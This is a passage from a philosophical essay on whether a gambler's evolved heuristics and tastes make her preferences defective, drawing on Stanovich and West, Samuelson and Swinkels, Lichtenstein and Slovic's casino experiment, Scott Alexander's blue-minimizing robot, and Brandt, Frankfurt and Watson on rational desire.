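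If her rule and her values are both sound, the remedy is to change her surroundings or teach her how random machines behave. Gigerenzer and his colleagues have taught doctors to turn percentages into counts, and casinos could do something similar for players. Suppose a machine pays $9 on one spin in ten, and so keeps an average of ten cents of every dollar bet. A notice could give players figures that they can't work out from the house edge alone. If 100 people each play 500 one-dollar spins, about 20 will go home ahead, and after ten such evenings only about one player in 200 will be ahead overall.

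Such a notice would probably make little difference to Mollie, the video poker player who already knew her chances and played to stay in the zone. She wasn't relying on a streak, so a defense of expecting streaks has no bearing on whether she should play.

### The person's goals and the genes' goals

The psychologists Keith Stanovich and Richard West think that evolutionary defences of human reasoning use the wrong measure of success. Selection favours traits that help the genes producing them to spread, whether or not those traits benefit the people who have them. They made this objection in 2000 and again in a 2003 chapter, *Evolutionary versus instrumental goals: How evolutionary psychology misconceives human rationality*.

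Suppose cautious people have two children each. Among people with a taste for great risks, eight in ten die young without children, and the other two have twelve each. The risk-takers average 2.4 children, so their taste is adaptive and spreads, although most of them would have been much better off without it. People can also do well by their own standards while failing by the standard of reproductive success, as they do when they use contraception.

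Stanovich and West also gave the Linda problem to 150 people, and 121 rated the feminist bank teller as more probable. Those 121 had scored an average of 82 points lower on the SAT, an American college admissions test, than the 29 who avoided the error. If the popular answer came from a more intelligent reading of the question, we would expect the people who gave it to have scored higher. Stanovich and West suggest that nearly everyone is drawn to the quick answer, and that people who are better at abstract thinking are more likely to override it.

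A defender could reply that the SAT also rewards ignoring context, so the two results may partly measure one skill, which could well explain the correlation. But a gambler needs that skill too, since she has to ignore the cherries on the reels and think of the slot machine as a source of random numbers.

Some evolutionary psychologists accept that what was adaptive can differ from what is logical. In *Reversing figure and ground in the rationality debate*, DeKay, Haselton and Kirkpatrick reply to Stanovich and West that the mind evolved to produce adaptive inferences, not logically correct ones. This helps to explain why people make errors in modern tests, but it doesn't give a gambler any reason to be content with her errors.

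A better reply is that many of the programme's tests have nothing to do with reproduction. Take-the-best won its contest by making correct predictions, and Samuels and colleagues note that accuracy is central to how Gigerenzer evaluates reasoning. Other tests measure money. Collins describes a study in which most portfolios of shares that people recognised beat the market, though the researchers warned that it was a single trial while prices were rising. People want accurate predictions and good returns for themselves, so a rule that delivers them serves people's own goals as well as reproduction.

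However, this reply justifies a rule only in settings where the rule has passed such a test. Expecting streaks works well when outcomes clump, but when Scheibehenne and colleagues had students choose between simulated slot machines, this expectation seems to have led many of them to choose the worse bet.

### Whether evolution excuses the gambler

Even if a rule benefits the person who uses it, she may not deserve credit for using it. Boudry and colleagues object to what they call a *locus shift*, in which a writer shows why natural selection favored a rule and then treats those reasons as the person's own.

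They illustrate the difference with two kinds of caution. A driver who fastens her seat belt because she knows that a crash is unlikely but could kill her has done the reasoning herself. Another person avoids black cats because he believes they bring bad luck. Error management theory might explain his belief as the less harmful kind of mistake, but that doesn't make it reasonable, and he deserves no more credit for it than for having a sophisticated immune system.

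The locus shift is easy to miss because "benefit" can mean several things. A rule that helped in the past may no longer help. A rule may also benefit genes while harming the animal that carries them, as when a honeybee dies defending a hive full of close relatives. And a false belief can be useful if it makes someone careful. Boudry and colleagues are mainly concerned with whether beliefs are well founded, and none of these benefits gives a gambler good grounds for expecting a win.

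Boudry and colleagues hold that using a heuristic automatically is neither rational nor irrational. For example, a baseball player can catch a high ball by running so that the angle of his gaze stays constant, but few players know that they do this. The same judgement should then apply to a gambler who repeats a winning bet without thinking. Boudry and colleagues instead criticize someone who believes that a streak will continue despite having good evidence that it won't.

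On their view, a newcomer at an unfamiliar machine can reasonably suspect a pattern. But a regular who has studied statistics, inspected the roulette wheel and still thinks a number is due is committing a fallacy, even if that expectation would be reasonable in a world without casinos. Many experienced gamblers feel the same pull and resist it, so it is at least possible to resist.

This seems right about the regular at the roulette table, but the slot machine player is harder to judge. She can't inspect the program that picks the symbols, so how much she ought to know depends partly on what the casino tells her. An evolved pull might also make her somewhat less blameworthy if it is very hard to resist, though her belief would still be false.

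### What the two camps still dispute

Samuels and colleagues argue that the two camps disagree much less than their rhetoric suggests. Kahneman and Tversky's followers hold that people often misjudge probabilities because they rely on rules of thumb. Evolutionary psychologists hold that people often judge them well because selection gave them good mechanisms for handling the kind of information their ancestors had. Both claims can be true. Evolutionary psychologists can hardly deny the first, since they take pride in improving people's answers by rewording the questions, which implies that the original answers contained errors.

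Part of the confusion arises when people don't say which situations a mechanism is supposed to handle. Ground squirrels call out when they see a hawk overhead. Hawks are the *proper domain* of this response, the input that selection shaped it to handle. Its *actual domain* is everything that triggers it, including a hawk-shaped drone. If the expectation of streaks evolved for foraging, its proper domain is clumped food, and its actual domain includes slot machines. Both camps can accept that this expectation works well for food and can mislead people at slot machines.

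Samuels and colleagues do find some real disagreements, including one about what probability means. Gigerenzer has argued that, if probability strictly means frequency, the probability of a single event is a meaningless idea, so nobody can violate probability theory by misjudging one. Samuels and colleagues answer that the correct response to a meaningless question would then be "Huh?" and not a number. This dispute matters little for slot machines, because a player who thinks wins tend to follow wins is making a claim about frequencies, and a record of a few thousand spins would show she is wrong.

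The camps also disagree about how to explain the errors. Kahneman and Tversky appeal to *representativeness*, judging how likely something is by how typical it seems. Gigerenzer thinks this is too vague to be an explanation. Which explanation is right could matter for gambling. If people expect streaks because they have a rule for finding food, pictures of fruit on slot machine reels might strengthen that expectation, and plain numbers might weaken it. There is less reason for the pictures to matter if people judge sequences by how typical they look.

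In the case of gambling, the strongest remaining disagreement is about the regular gambler who has every reason to know that the outcomes are independent and still bets on a pattern. Both camps can agree that her expectation is false and that it may have come from a useful rule. Pinker blames the game, which is designed to defeat that rule. Boudry and colleagues think she is also reasoning badly, because she has the information she needs and doesn't use it.

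## The view that values are themselves evolved rules of thumb

The fourth position is that the values of the woman at the slot machine have the same kind of origin as her errors. The earlier positions all judge her by some standard, such as her savings, her enjoyment or the accuracy of her beliefs. But she may want savings because ancestors who liked to keep something in reserve left more descendants, and she may enjoy suspense because ancestors who enjoyed it explored more and found more food. On this view, when she gambles away her savings, one rule of thumb overrides another. If natural selection produced both tastes, along with any tendency to expect streaks, it is hard to say which of them are errors and which are her true values.

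People care about things such as food, friends and status for their own sake. They aren't trying to have as many descendants as possible, as Yudkowsky's essay explains. Since only descendants count in evolution, we might instead expect people to want nothing but descendants, and to work out when eating would serve that goal.

### Why a taste can beat a calculation

*Information, evolution and utility* (Samuelson and Swinkels, 2006) shows that wanting only descendants would work best for people who fully understood how the world works. Nobody understands it that well. A woman, for example, can't learn by trial and error which nutrients lead to healthy births, because she won't have enough children to find out. A liking for carrots solves this problem, and it can evolve far more easily than innate knowledge of vitamin A. People vary in how much they like carrots, and selection favours whichever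 strength of liking leads to the most descendants, however complicated the reasons.

In their model, an agent decides once whether to accept an option, such as eating some food. If she eats, she succeeds with probability *p*, and if she doesn't, she succeeds with probability *q*. Success might mean surviving long enough to reproduce. She doesn't observe *p* and *q* directly. She gets a signal about each and uses a single rule to turn both signals into estimates, *p̂* and *q̂*. Success is worth 1 to her, and the act of eating is worth *y*, whatever happens afterwards. She therefore eats if

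*y* + *p̂* > *q̂*.

People differ in *y*, and those whose *y* leads to the most successes come to dominate the population.

In one of Samuelson and Swinkels' examples, eating gives an agent a chance of success anywhere from 0 to 100 per cent, with every value equally likely, and she always knows what it is. She might, for instance, be able to see how big a rival guarding the food is. Going without always gives her a one-in-three chance, but she doesn't know this, and her guess is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100 per cent.

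One day eating offers a 50 per cent chance of success, and she guesses that going without offers 70 per cent, when it really offers 33. If she has no taste for food, she goes hungry and has the lower chance. If she has a taste worth a third of a success, it adds 33 points to the value she puts on eating, which brings it to 83, so she eats. The taste can also lead her to the worse choice. When eating offers 20 per cent and she guesses 45 for going without, the taste makes her eat, and she loses 13 percentage points. The results below are averaged over all possible days.

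| Agent | Average chance of success |
|---|---|
| No taste for food (*y* = 0) | 50.0% |
| Moderate taste (*y* = 1/3) | 52.5% |
| Taste so strong that she always eats (*y* = 1) | 50.0% |
| No taste, but perfect information | 55.6% |

The moderate taste is the best one for an agent with her information. To see why, consider the days when she is exactly torn between the two options. Without a taste for food, she is torn when her guess about going without happens to equal what eating offers. On those days eating gives her 50 per cent on average and going without gives 33, so she would gain by leaning towards food. With a taste of one third, she can be torn only when eating offers between 0 and 67 per cent. These values average 33 per cent, the same as going without, so leaning further would gain her nothing. Samuelson and Swinkels prove that this holds generally. The best *y* satisfies

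E[*p* − *q* | *y* + *p̂* = *q̂*] = 0,

which means that when she is torn, the two options really are equally good on average.

Even with a better rule for turning signals into estimates, a person would usually still need tastes, as long as she had to use the same rule in many different situations. Samuelson and Swinkels admit that nobody is limited to one rule, but they think any real set of rules must be coarse compared with the variety of situations people meet.

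In this model, a taste makes up for something the agent fails to understand, so its strength need not match the importance of its object. People who like sex and know what leads to it don't need a separate taste for courtship. But the urge to blink is so strong that hardly anyone can resist it for more than a few seconds, presumably because our ancestors rarely had good information in favour of resisting it.

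### Desires that do the work of heuristics

The taste for food in the example amounts to the rule "when in doubt, eat". This rule is a heuristic because it uses almost no information and works well enough in the conditions that produced it. But the woman experiences it as simply liking food, not as following a rule or making a guess.

A foraging rule could take the form of a belief or a desire. After finding fruit, one forager believes there is more nearby, while another simply feels like carrying on. Both keep searching the same patch. If both play a slot machine after being told how it works, the first should lose interest after a win, but the second may feel as keen as ever because she has no false belief to correct.

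Samuelson and Swinkels suggest that selection sometimes favours feelings that persist despite contrary information. Suppose a swamp has poisonous snakes that kill one in 1,000 visitors on each crossing, and the rest notice nothing. A poisonous mushroom kills two in 1,000 people who eat it and makes the others sick. The mushroom is more dangerous on any one occasion, but survivors know to stop eating it. Someone who crosses the swamp every day gets no such warning, and her chance of dying within 1,000 crossings is about 63 per cent. A fear of snakes that persists even when she thinks she knows the swamp is safe therefore helps her survive. This may be why many people fear snakes and few fear mushrooms.

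The model also explains temptation differently from Bernheim and Rangel. Samuelson and Swinkels suppose that people tend to have better information about how to get food than about whether to eat it. A hunter can learn this year's migration routes, but he can learn little about the next famine from several good years. He would benefit from a stronger push towards food already in front of him. In one of their examples, the best push is worth 3/8 of a success when the option is in plain view and 1/8 when it isn't. Selection can produce this difference by making it unpleasant to leave visible food uneaten, which is why people put the cashews back in the cupboard before dinner.

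On this account, a gambler's conflict near a casino need not be a malfunction, or even a result of living in modern surroundings. Refusing an attractive option nearby is supposed to hurt. The two accounts predict different behaviour from a gambler who is certain she could walk past the casino without playing. In Bernheim and Rangel's model, she gains nothing by taking a longer route home, while in Samuelson and Swinkels' model she might still take it to avoid the discomfort of refusing. Researchers could look for gamblers who go out of their way to avoid casinos they are sure they would resist.

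Robson and Samuelson (2011) extend this kind of reasoning in *The evolution of decision and experienced utility* to the gap between how much people want something and how much they enjoy it. They argue that the gap may solve an evolutionary design problem. If so, even a gambler who wants to play without enjoying it may have a brain that is working as selection shaped it to work.

The theoretical model shows that selection could favour tastes for things other than descendants, but not that a love of suspense, or any other particular taste, spread for this reason. The agent in the model also still cares about reproductive success in addition to food. Many real people don't want children at all, so their values are even further from what selection favours.

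### A robot without a goal

Some people conclude from accounts like this one that if a person's desires are just rules that run when triggered, she may have no goals for her behaviour to go against. The blogger Scott Alexander develops this idea in *The Blue-Minimizing Robot*.

His robot has a camera and a laser. It rolls forward, sweeps the camera around, and fires at any area of the image with enough blue in it. Someone watching would conclude that its goal is to rid the world of blue things. But if we put it in a room where a grey projector casts a hologram of a blue object, the robot ignores the projector and shoots at the hologram, to no effect. If we fit a lens that inverts colours, the robot shoots at yellow things and makes no attempt to remove the lens.

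Alexander then imagines giving the robot human-level intelligence that can't alter its program. The robot now understands holograms, but it still fires at them. If it has concluded from watching itself that its mission is to destroy blue, it will be horrified to find itself shooting at yellow and will wonder what happened to its willpower. Alexander thinks the mistake was to assume the robot had a mission. He writes, "The robot is a behavior-executor, not a utility-maximizer." Its makers may have wanted to destroy something blue, but the robot had no such goal.

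If people are like this, the woman at the slot machine is running a program that once led to food, and her belief that she really wants to save money is a story she tells to make sense of her behaviour. She then isn't failing at anything when she loses. The earlier positions would share a mistake, because they all assume that she wants something and ask whether gambling gets it for her.

An obvious reply is that a mechanism can explain a goal without showing that the goal is unreal. A pocket calculator really adds, even though it only passes current through circuits. Similarly, a woman's wish to buy a flat may consist entirely of activity in her brain and still be a real wish.

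One commenter on the essay pointed out that the robot's decisions don't depend on their effects. It fires in the same way whether or not firing destroys anything. A woman saving for a flat behaves differently. If her bank closes, she opens an account somewhere else, and if she inherits a flat, she may stop saving. She changes what she does when a different action would serve her goal better, and this seems to be most of what it means to have a goal.

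Her gambling may be different. If she keeps pressing the button after learning that the machine is broken and can't pay out, and gets no pleasure from it, then that part of her behaviour resembles the robot's. A person can pursue some goals and also run a few programs that serve no goal, so the robot may be a good model of some gambling even though it is a poor model of a whole human life.

Another commenter argued that people, unlike the robot, can say what they want, and may say they would like to defer to a wiser version of themselves. A third imagined a robot that gives the same thoughtful answer and then goes back to shooting at blue. That is a fair warning against relying on words alone. But unlike the robot's answer, what people say about their goals often affects what they do. A gambler who says she wants to stop may ask a casino to ban her the next morning.

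### Preferences made on the spot

Psychologists have another reason to doubt that people have settled preferences, one that doesn't depend on evolution. As mentioned earlier, the bets people choose can conflict with the bets they price higher. *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling* (Lichtenstein and Slovic, 1972) describes one of the best-known demonstrations, a game run on the balcony of the Four Queens casino in Las Vegas. It analyses 53 complete games played by 44 volunteers with their own money. At least seven of the players were casino dealers.

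Players first chose between pairs of bets with the same average return. In one pair, the safer bet gave 11 chances in 12 of winning 10 chips and one chance of losing 2. The riskier bet gave 5 chances in 12 of winning 65 chips and 7 of losing 31. Both return 9 chips on average. Later, each player saw the same bets one at a time and named the lowest price at which she would sell each one back to the dealer. A roulette wheel then determined the dealer's offer. If the offer was at least as high as her price, she sold the bet for the amount offered. Otherwise, she played it. A player could not gain, and might lose, by naming a price that differed from what the bet was worth to her.

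People with a settled ranking of the bets should have put a higher price on the bet they chose. The results for bets with a positive average return were as follows.

| Earlier choice | Priced the safer bet higher | Priced the long shot higher |
|---|---|---|
| Safer bet (229 times) | 44 | 185 |
| Long shot (255 times) | 25 | 230 |

When players had chosen the safer bet, they later put a higher price on the long shot 81 per cent of the time. Lichtenstein and Slovic think that a person pricing a bet starts from the amount she could win, such as 65 chips, and doesn't reduce it enough to allow for the odds. The prize influences her less when she chooses between two bets.

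Players might instead have asked high prices for long shots because they wanted to keep them and enjoy the action. To test this, Lichtenstein and Slovic included mirror-image bets that lost chips on average. If players had wanted the action, they would have been reluctant to pay to avoid the losing long shots. But in 85 of the 112 cases where they had chosen the losing long shot over its safer partner, they later valued it less. This second result is a little weaker because the researchers had to leave out about a third of the answers on losing bets, mostly where a player had given one bet in the pair a positive price and the other a negative one.

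At the time, Lichtenstein and Slovic treated the reversals as a bias that did "an injustice to" a person's "underlying system of values". *The construction of preference* (Slovic, 1995) describes a more radical view, which had by then become a main theme of research on decisions. On this view, people often construct a preference when asked for one, instead of looking up one they already have. Slovic asks in what sense preferences exist if different ways of asking produce different rankings.

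The casino experiment supports this view only for choices between options that are hard to compare. The two bets in each pair had the same average return, so players had to weigh a better chance against a bigger prize, and they may never have decided how to do that. There is no sign that any of them would have hesitated to choose ten chips over two. The experiment therefore suggests that people lack a precise ranking of hard-to-compare options, which is a much weaker claim than that they lack values.

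This still makes it hard to know what the woman at the slot machine prefers. She may have no answer to whether an evening's suspense is worth $50 until somebody asks her. Consistent behaviour wouldn't settle the question either. Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec report in *Coherent Arbitrariness* that an arbitrary number, sometimes taken from a person's social security number, strongly influenced what people would first pay for a familiar product. Their later valuations were in a sensible order, with higher prices for better or larger items. Similarly, a gambler might cut back when the price of gambling rises, as Brown and colleagues found, even if chance had largely determined how much she was willing to spend in the first place.

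### Keeping the values

Someone can accept this whole account of how preferences arise and still keep her values, because explaining where values came from doesn't settle whether they are good. For example, learning that parental love spread because it kept children alive gives a mother no reason to love her child less.

Samuelson and Swinkels argue that an evolved feeling can contain useful advice. A pregnant woman's cravings may point to nutrients she needs, even if she can't say why, and discomfort about a business deal may signal a problem with it. They would ignore the advice when the world has clearly changed. For example, few people today need to put on 20 pounds before winter. They also accept that a person can see exactly why selection gave her a desire and still disagree about whether the result is desirable.

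The same approach separates two things that might keep the woman at the slot machine. One is a feeling that she should carry on after a win. This feeling is a guide to where she can find more, but it is worthless at a machine whose spins are independent, so she can ignore it. The other is her enjoyment of suspense, which isn't a guide to anything, so she would need a reason other than the independence of the spins to give it up.

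### Justice, friendship and the urge to gamble

If a sensible person should ignore the urge to gamble because it is only a leftover from foraging, the same argument could apply to things that most people would hate to give up. In *Terminal Bias*, a post on the forum LessWrong, the writer follows this reasoning until it makes them uncomfortable.

The post treats the sense of justice as a heuristic for repeated cooperation. In a *prisoner's dilemma*, each of two people does better by cheating, whatever the other does, but both do worse if both cheat than if both cooperate. Suppose each earns 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both cheat, while someone who cheats a cooperator earns 5 and leaves the other with nothing. A player using *tit-for-tat* cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's last move. Over ten rounds, two such players earn 30 points each. A constant cheat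 who meets one of them earns only 14 (5 in the first round and 1 in each of the other nine). The writer thinks our wish to punish wrongdoers looks a lot like this strategy, and that it arose because our ancestors often faced similar situations.

Tit-for-tat can also go wrong. If one of two tit-for-tat players cheats by accident, they take turns punishing each other from then on and average 2.5 points a round instead of 3. The post's writer also imagines a man, Dan, who kills his girlfriend because he has poor self-control. Psychologists are confident that a two-month course, which the writer admits doesn't exist in reality, would turn him into a decent member of society. The course costs a few thousand dollars, while prison would cost hundreds of thousands and take up much of Dan's life. The writer would choose the course, and sees the wish to punish Dan anyway as a useful instinct applied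 in the wrong place.

The psychologist Joshua Greene makes a related claim about moral intuitions, comparing them to a camera's automatic settings, which suit ordinary scenes but can fail in unfamiliar ones. Cass Sunstein similarly argues that people rely on moral heuristics that generally work well but sometimes lead to serious mistakes.

The writer then notices that love and friendship have similar histories. A clever enough strategist might find a mate or secure allies more efficiently without them. The argument that seemed to discredit justice therefore also threatens love and friendship, which the writer is determined to protect. The writer doesn't care whether something else would serve love's purpose better, but admits that defenders of punishment say the same about justice.

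Someone who thinks we must be consistent could accept the conclusion and discard all three. But then she would also have to discard the wish for savings that made gambling look foolish, since it has the same kind of history, and she would have no reason left to discard anything. She might answer that an impartial concern for everyone's welfare comes from reasoning and so passes the test. The post relies on a standard of this kind, and one commenter asked why anybody should accept it. It is hard to see how reasoning alone could produce such a concern in someone without sympathy for others, and sympathy presumably evolved too.

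The definition of a misfire gives a better reason to resist the conclusion. Suppose friendship spread because friends help each other through hard times. A woman who sits with a dying friend will never get any help in return. Her friendship is working as it evolved to, but it isn't producing the result it was selected for, so it is a misfire. Almost nobody would think she should go home. A value can therefore misfire without giving its holder any reason to drop it, and anyone who wants to drop the urge to gamble needs a reason other than that it misfires.

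The post ends by proposing that all our evolved inclinations lie on a scale, according to how important they are to us and how much they undermine the others. We call those at one end values and those at the other end biases. Gambling that empties a woman's savings and brings her little joy belongs near the bias end, and friendship near the value end.

A commenter objected that love sabotages other values as well. The commenter had made career sacrifices for love and didn't regret them. The writer replied that everything worth having uses up time and money, but that a bias also damages a person's ability to decide how to use them. This distinction works fairly well for gambling. Fifty dollars for an evening of suspense is a cost, while a belief in streaks that makes a gambler stay three hours longer than she meant to is sabotage. The distinction works less well for love, which can also impair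 judgement. The commenter also complained that a scale is of little use without a way to calculate a position on it.

Justice is the hardest of the three cases because people value it partly as a means. If someone wants to punish criminals only to prevent crime, we can ask whether punishment prevents it, and Dan's course might change her mind. But calculating the benefit case by case has a drawback, which another commenter on the post illustrated with a productive man who murders the only person he would ever want to kill. He poses no further danger, so punishing him has no direct benefit. The commenter would punish him anyway, because letting him off would weaken the threat of punishment for anyone else considering murder. People who feel strongly that murderers deserve punishment make that threat more credible than people who reopen the question each time. Like the fear of snakes, the feeling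 may work partly because argument doesn't easily change it.

Other people want Dan to suffer because they think he deserves it, whether or not it deters anybody. They aren't mistaken about what punishment achieves, so pointing out that their feeling evolved to support cooperation doesn't change their minds. To persuade them, we would have to appeal to something else they care about, such as the decent life Dan could lead after the course.

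## Whether explaining a preference by a misfire discredits it

Someone who sits with a dying friend is acting on an evolved inclination that misfires, and few people would think the worse of her. But people often argue against the woman at the slot machine as if a misfire were enough:

1. The woman's preference for playing on comes from a heuristic that spread because it helped people find food.
2. At a slot machine, this heuristic doesn't help anyone find food.
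3. Therefore, her preference is defective.

The conclusion could be false even if both premises are true. Sexual desire spread because it led to children, and a couple using contraception have sex without having children. By the same reasoning, their desire for each other would be defective, which hardly anyone would accept.

The argument is valid only with the added premise that a preference is defective whenever the heuristic behind it fails at the function it was selected for. This premise is hard to believe, because what helps genes spread can be bad for the person who carries them. In *The Wisdom of Nature*, a chapter on improving human bodies and minds, Bostrom and Sandberg (2008) distinguish function from benefit. They define an enhancement as a change that makes some part of a person work better than it does in its normal healthy state, or that adds a new ability. They point out that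 we might have no reason to want some enhancements, such as sweat glands that produce more sweat in hot weather.

A weaker and more plausible premise is that what people want overlaps considerably with what selection favours. Bostrom and Sandberg note this overlap, pointing out that people value health and good eyesight for themselves. If a rule that used to keep people healthy stops doing so, they lose something they wanted. A misfire is therefore a reason to check whether a preference does harm, but the harm has to be judged by some standard other than the misfire itself.

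Arguing that a preference is defective because it comes from a misfire resembles the *genetic fallacy*, the mistake of judging an idea by its origin when the origin has no bearing on its merits. The chemist August Kekulé said he got the idea of benzene's ring structure from a daydream about a snake biting its own tail. Chemists accept the ring because experiments support it, even though daydreams are a poor way to learn chemistry. The fallacy can also make a preference look better than it is, as when someone defends revenge by saying that it helped our ancestors.

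### When the origin matters

The origin of a preference matters if the preference depends on a belief and the origin gives us reason to doubt that belief. *The Evolutionary Heuristic and Rationality Techniques*, a post on LessWrong, gives the example of judging a danger by the stories we hear about it. If a hunter-gatherer heard that a lion had eaten someone, the victim was probably from her own band or a neighbouring one, so she had good reason to watch out for lions. An American who hears about a shark attack probably heard about it on the news, and the attack may have happened hundreds of miles away.

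Suppose a woman stays out of the sea because she heard a story about a shark attack. Learning that her fear came from the story removes her reason for thinking the water dangerous, but it doesn't show that the water is safe, since there may be sharks off her beach. She should look up the figures on attacks. If she stays out because the water is cold, neither the risk of sharks nor the evolutionary origin of such fears bears on her preference.

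The same goes for a gambler who keeps playing after two wins only because she expects a third. If her expectation comes from a rule for finding food, she has no reason to trust it at a slot machine.

In *Irrational Desires*, Hubin calls a desire *basic* if no other desire motivates it. Wanting a drink of water is usually basic, while wanting to turn on the tap comes from wanting the drink and believing that the tap will provide it. A gambler who wants to press the button because she wants money has the second sort of desire, which can rest on a mistake, but her love of suspense may be basic. David Hume thought that reason could criticise a passion only if the passion rested on a false supposition or led someone to choose means that wouldn't work. Otherwise, he saw nothing unreasonable even in preferring "the destruction of the whole world to the scratching of my finger" (quoted in lecture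 notes from MIT OpenCourseWare).

A person may not be at fault even for a preference that rests on a false belief. Parfit (2001) imagines wrongly believing that his hotel is on fire. It may then be rational for him to jump into the canal, although he has no reason to jump. The same could be true of the newcomer who reasonably suspects a pattern in an unfamiliar machine.

### Why an evolved trait may not suit us

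Bostrom and Sandberg think that anyone proposing to improve on human nature should first explain why, if the change would be an improvement, we haven't already evolved that way. One possible answer is that conditions have changed. Fast blood clotting was worth having when people often got wounded. Wounds are now rarer, so the risk of dangerous clots matters relatively more, and some people take aspirin to reduce it. Bostrom and Sandberg explain the sweet tooth in the same way, since people in rich countries now face a greater risk from obesity and diabetes than from hunger.

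Another possible answer is that selection favoured something other than what we want. Bostrom and Sandberg give the example of contraception, which lets people have sex and choose when to have children. They compare this to a mediocre technician who could never design a car but could turn a BMW into a rain collector. They add that selection may eventually remove the mismatch by favouring people who directly want as many children as possible.

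They also mention tools that evolution couldn't supply. One commenter on the LessWrong post suggested writing, since our ancestors couldn't evolve erasable surfaces on their bodies and ink glands in their index fingers. A gambler who keeps a written tally of her losses is using such a remedy.

These answers suggest different attitudes to a misfire. If a rule misfires because conditions have changed, the failure is likely to hurt the person, since the rule often served something she still wants, such as health or safety. The sweet tooth is one example, and fear of snakes among people who never meet one is another. If her values differ from what selection favoured, the misfire may be good for her, as contraception often is. Love for an adopted child is also of this second kind, because the parents want the child to flourish whether or not this spreads their genes.

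Gambling belongs in both groups. The expectation of streaks misfires because conditions have changed, but a gambler may want to keep her love of suspense even if it serves no further purpose. We therefore need to know what she values before we can classify her case. Another commenter, who had written half a master's thesis on Bostrom and Sandberg's method, complained that a trait's history often reveals little about how it works now.

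### Facing the facts

A better test would use facts about the person as she is today. The philosopher Richard Brandt proposed one in his 1979 book *A Theory of the Good and the Right*. In *Brandt's Search for Rational Desires*, Sennett explains that the person repeatedly brings the relevant facts to mind, as vividly as possible and at a suitable time. Nobody may influence her with praise, scolding, rewards or relaxation exercises. Brandt calls a desire rational if it would survive this process and irrational otherwise.

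The process does more than correct false beliefs. A woman may know the house edge but never add up her losses. If she loses $50 a week, Brandt would have her picture the $2,600 missing from her account at the end of the year, perhaps alongside the holiday she could have taken. The process can also weaken old associations, such as a liking for arcades that comes from happy days out with her father. *Brandt's Instrumentalism* objects that such a process separates healthy desires from unhealthy ones, rather than rational desires from irrational ones.

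Sennett objects that the most stubborn desires pass Brandt's test. A compulsive eater may know exactly what she is doing to herself, and an alcoholic may keep drinking after losing his family and his job. If the facts don't change what they want, their desires count as rational. Brandt accepted that desires learned firmly in childhood could pass for this reason.

The problem is worse for evolved desires. If Samuelson and Swinkels are right that selection sometimes favours feelings that persist despite contrary information, then a fear of snakes can pass Brandt's test because it doesn't respond to facts. Sennett suggests three categories. Desires that facts would remove are irrational, those that facts would create or strengthen are rational, and those that facts don't affect are neither. This improves on Brandt's test, because surviving the facts shows only that a desire doesn't depend on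 a mistake.

In a passage quoted by Loeb (1995), the philosopher Peter Railton asks what a fully informed person, free of errors in reasoning, would want herself to want in her actual situation. A woman who knows everything about snakes might still fear them and wish that she didn't. On Railton's account, that wish can count against the fear.

### Preferences that cost money

A preference might also be defective because it conflicts with the person's other preferences. Philosophers and economists illustrate the danger with a *money pump*, a series of trades that each look good to someone but together leave her where she started with less money.

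The casino players who chose the safer bet but put a higher price on the long shot could lose money through a series of trades they want to make. Suppose a player values a long shot at $12 and a safer bet at $8, but takes the safer bet when she has to choose between them. A dealer swaps her long shot for the safer bet, buys the safer bet from her for $8.50, and sells her the long shot for $11.50. She likes all three trades, but she ends up with the bet she began with and $3 less, and she loses another $3 each time she repeats them.

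Something must be wrong with her preferences as a set, but the money pump doesn't show which one is faulty. She could escape it by putting a lower price on the long shot or by choosing the long shot in the first place. She would also probably notice what was happening and stop.

Suppose another gambler pays a friend $5 every morning to look after her bank card and $10 every evening to get it back. She loses $15 a day before she places a bet. She may change her mind between morning and evening, so although this resembles a money pump, it doesn't show that her preferences conflict at any one time. To show such a conflict, we would need to find something she wants both morning and evening, such as a deposit for a flat. A gambler who would always rather gamble than save has no such conflict, however much she loses.

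### Willing and unwilling addicts

Consistency is a weak requirement, and many people would rather ask what a person thinks of her own desires. Frankfurt (1971), in *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person*, describes three drug addicts with the same irresistible craving. The unwilling addict hates the craving and struggles against it. The willing addict is delighted with it and would try to restore it if it began to fade. The third, whom Frankfurt calls a *wanton*, has no view about which of his desires should move him.

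The two addicts differ in what Frankfurt calls *second-order volitions*, which are desires to be moved to act by a particular desire. Wanting to have a desire isn't enough, since a doctor who treats addicts might want to feel a craving for the drug, to understand his patients better, without wanting to take it. The unwilling addict wants to act on his desire to abstain. On this test, his craving is defective and the willing addict's isn't, even though the cravings are equally strong and come from the same bodily condition.

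Watson (1975), in *Free Agency*, replies that second-order desires are just more desires. If a woman wants to gamble and wants not to want it, she has two desires in conflict, and nothing explains why the second should have more authority. She might not care which of them wins. Frankfurt answers that someone can commit herself so decisively to one desire that no further question arises. Watson thinks this is arbitrary, because it stops the questions without explaining why that desire should have more authority.

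Watson thinks the important distinction is between desiring something and valuing it. A squash player who is losing badly may want to smash his opponent in the face with his racquet without seeing any good in it. For Watson, a person's values are the aims and principles she would say, in a calm and honest moment, make for a good and defensible life. He warns that a desire can temporarily colour such judgements, so a woman who only thinks gambling is worthwhile when she is on the casino floor may not really value it.

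Watson thinks we value some activities only because we have appetites for them, so he is not saying that values come from reason and that evolved appetites merely interfere. Most people would feel they had lost something if capsules replaced food and they never felt hungry again, and someone who had never wanted tobacco would find smoking after dinner incomprehensible. A taste for suspense could be valuable to a gambler in the same way, even if it makes no sense to people without it.

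According to Metapsychology's *Agency and Answerability*, a review of Watson's essays, Frankfurt complained that Watson's account involves too much evaluating. The complaint seems fair in the case of love, since a mother doesn't need to decide that loving her child makes for a good life before the love counts as her own.

### Good laws and bad laws

All these tests take their standard from the person herself. A gambler could know the facts, have consistent preferences and approve of her gambling, and so pass every test. Some philosophers, including Derek Parfit and Joseph Raz, think she could still be wrong about what to want, because they hold that reasons come from facts about what is worth having and not from her desires.

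In the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle contrasts the person who acts against good values with the person whose values are bad. He compares the first to a city that has good laws but doesn't use them, and the second to a city that uses bad laws. The first person regrets what he does, and Aristotle thinks he can be cured, but the second has no regrets and is much harder to cure. A gambler who hates losing the rent money resembles the first person, while one who loses it cheerfully and sees nothing wrong with living this way may resemble the second.

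The fourth test can apply to people whom the others miss, but it is hard to use. A gambler who loses the rent money wrongs her children, which is a good reason to stop her but not evidence that suspense is a bad thing to want. The complaint that gambling produces nothing often applies to chess too. In an essay on responsibility, the philosopher Charles Taylor distinguishes rejecting a desire because it gets in the way of another from rejecting it because it is base or unworthy. A gambler could give up casinos for either reason. Defenders of the test have to show that a desire can be unworthy even when the gambler disagrees, and they have no agreed way to show this.

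### Five cases

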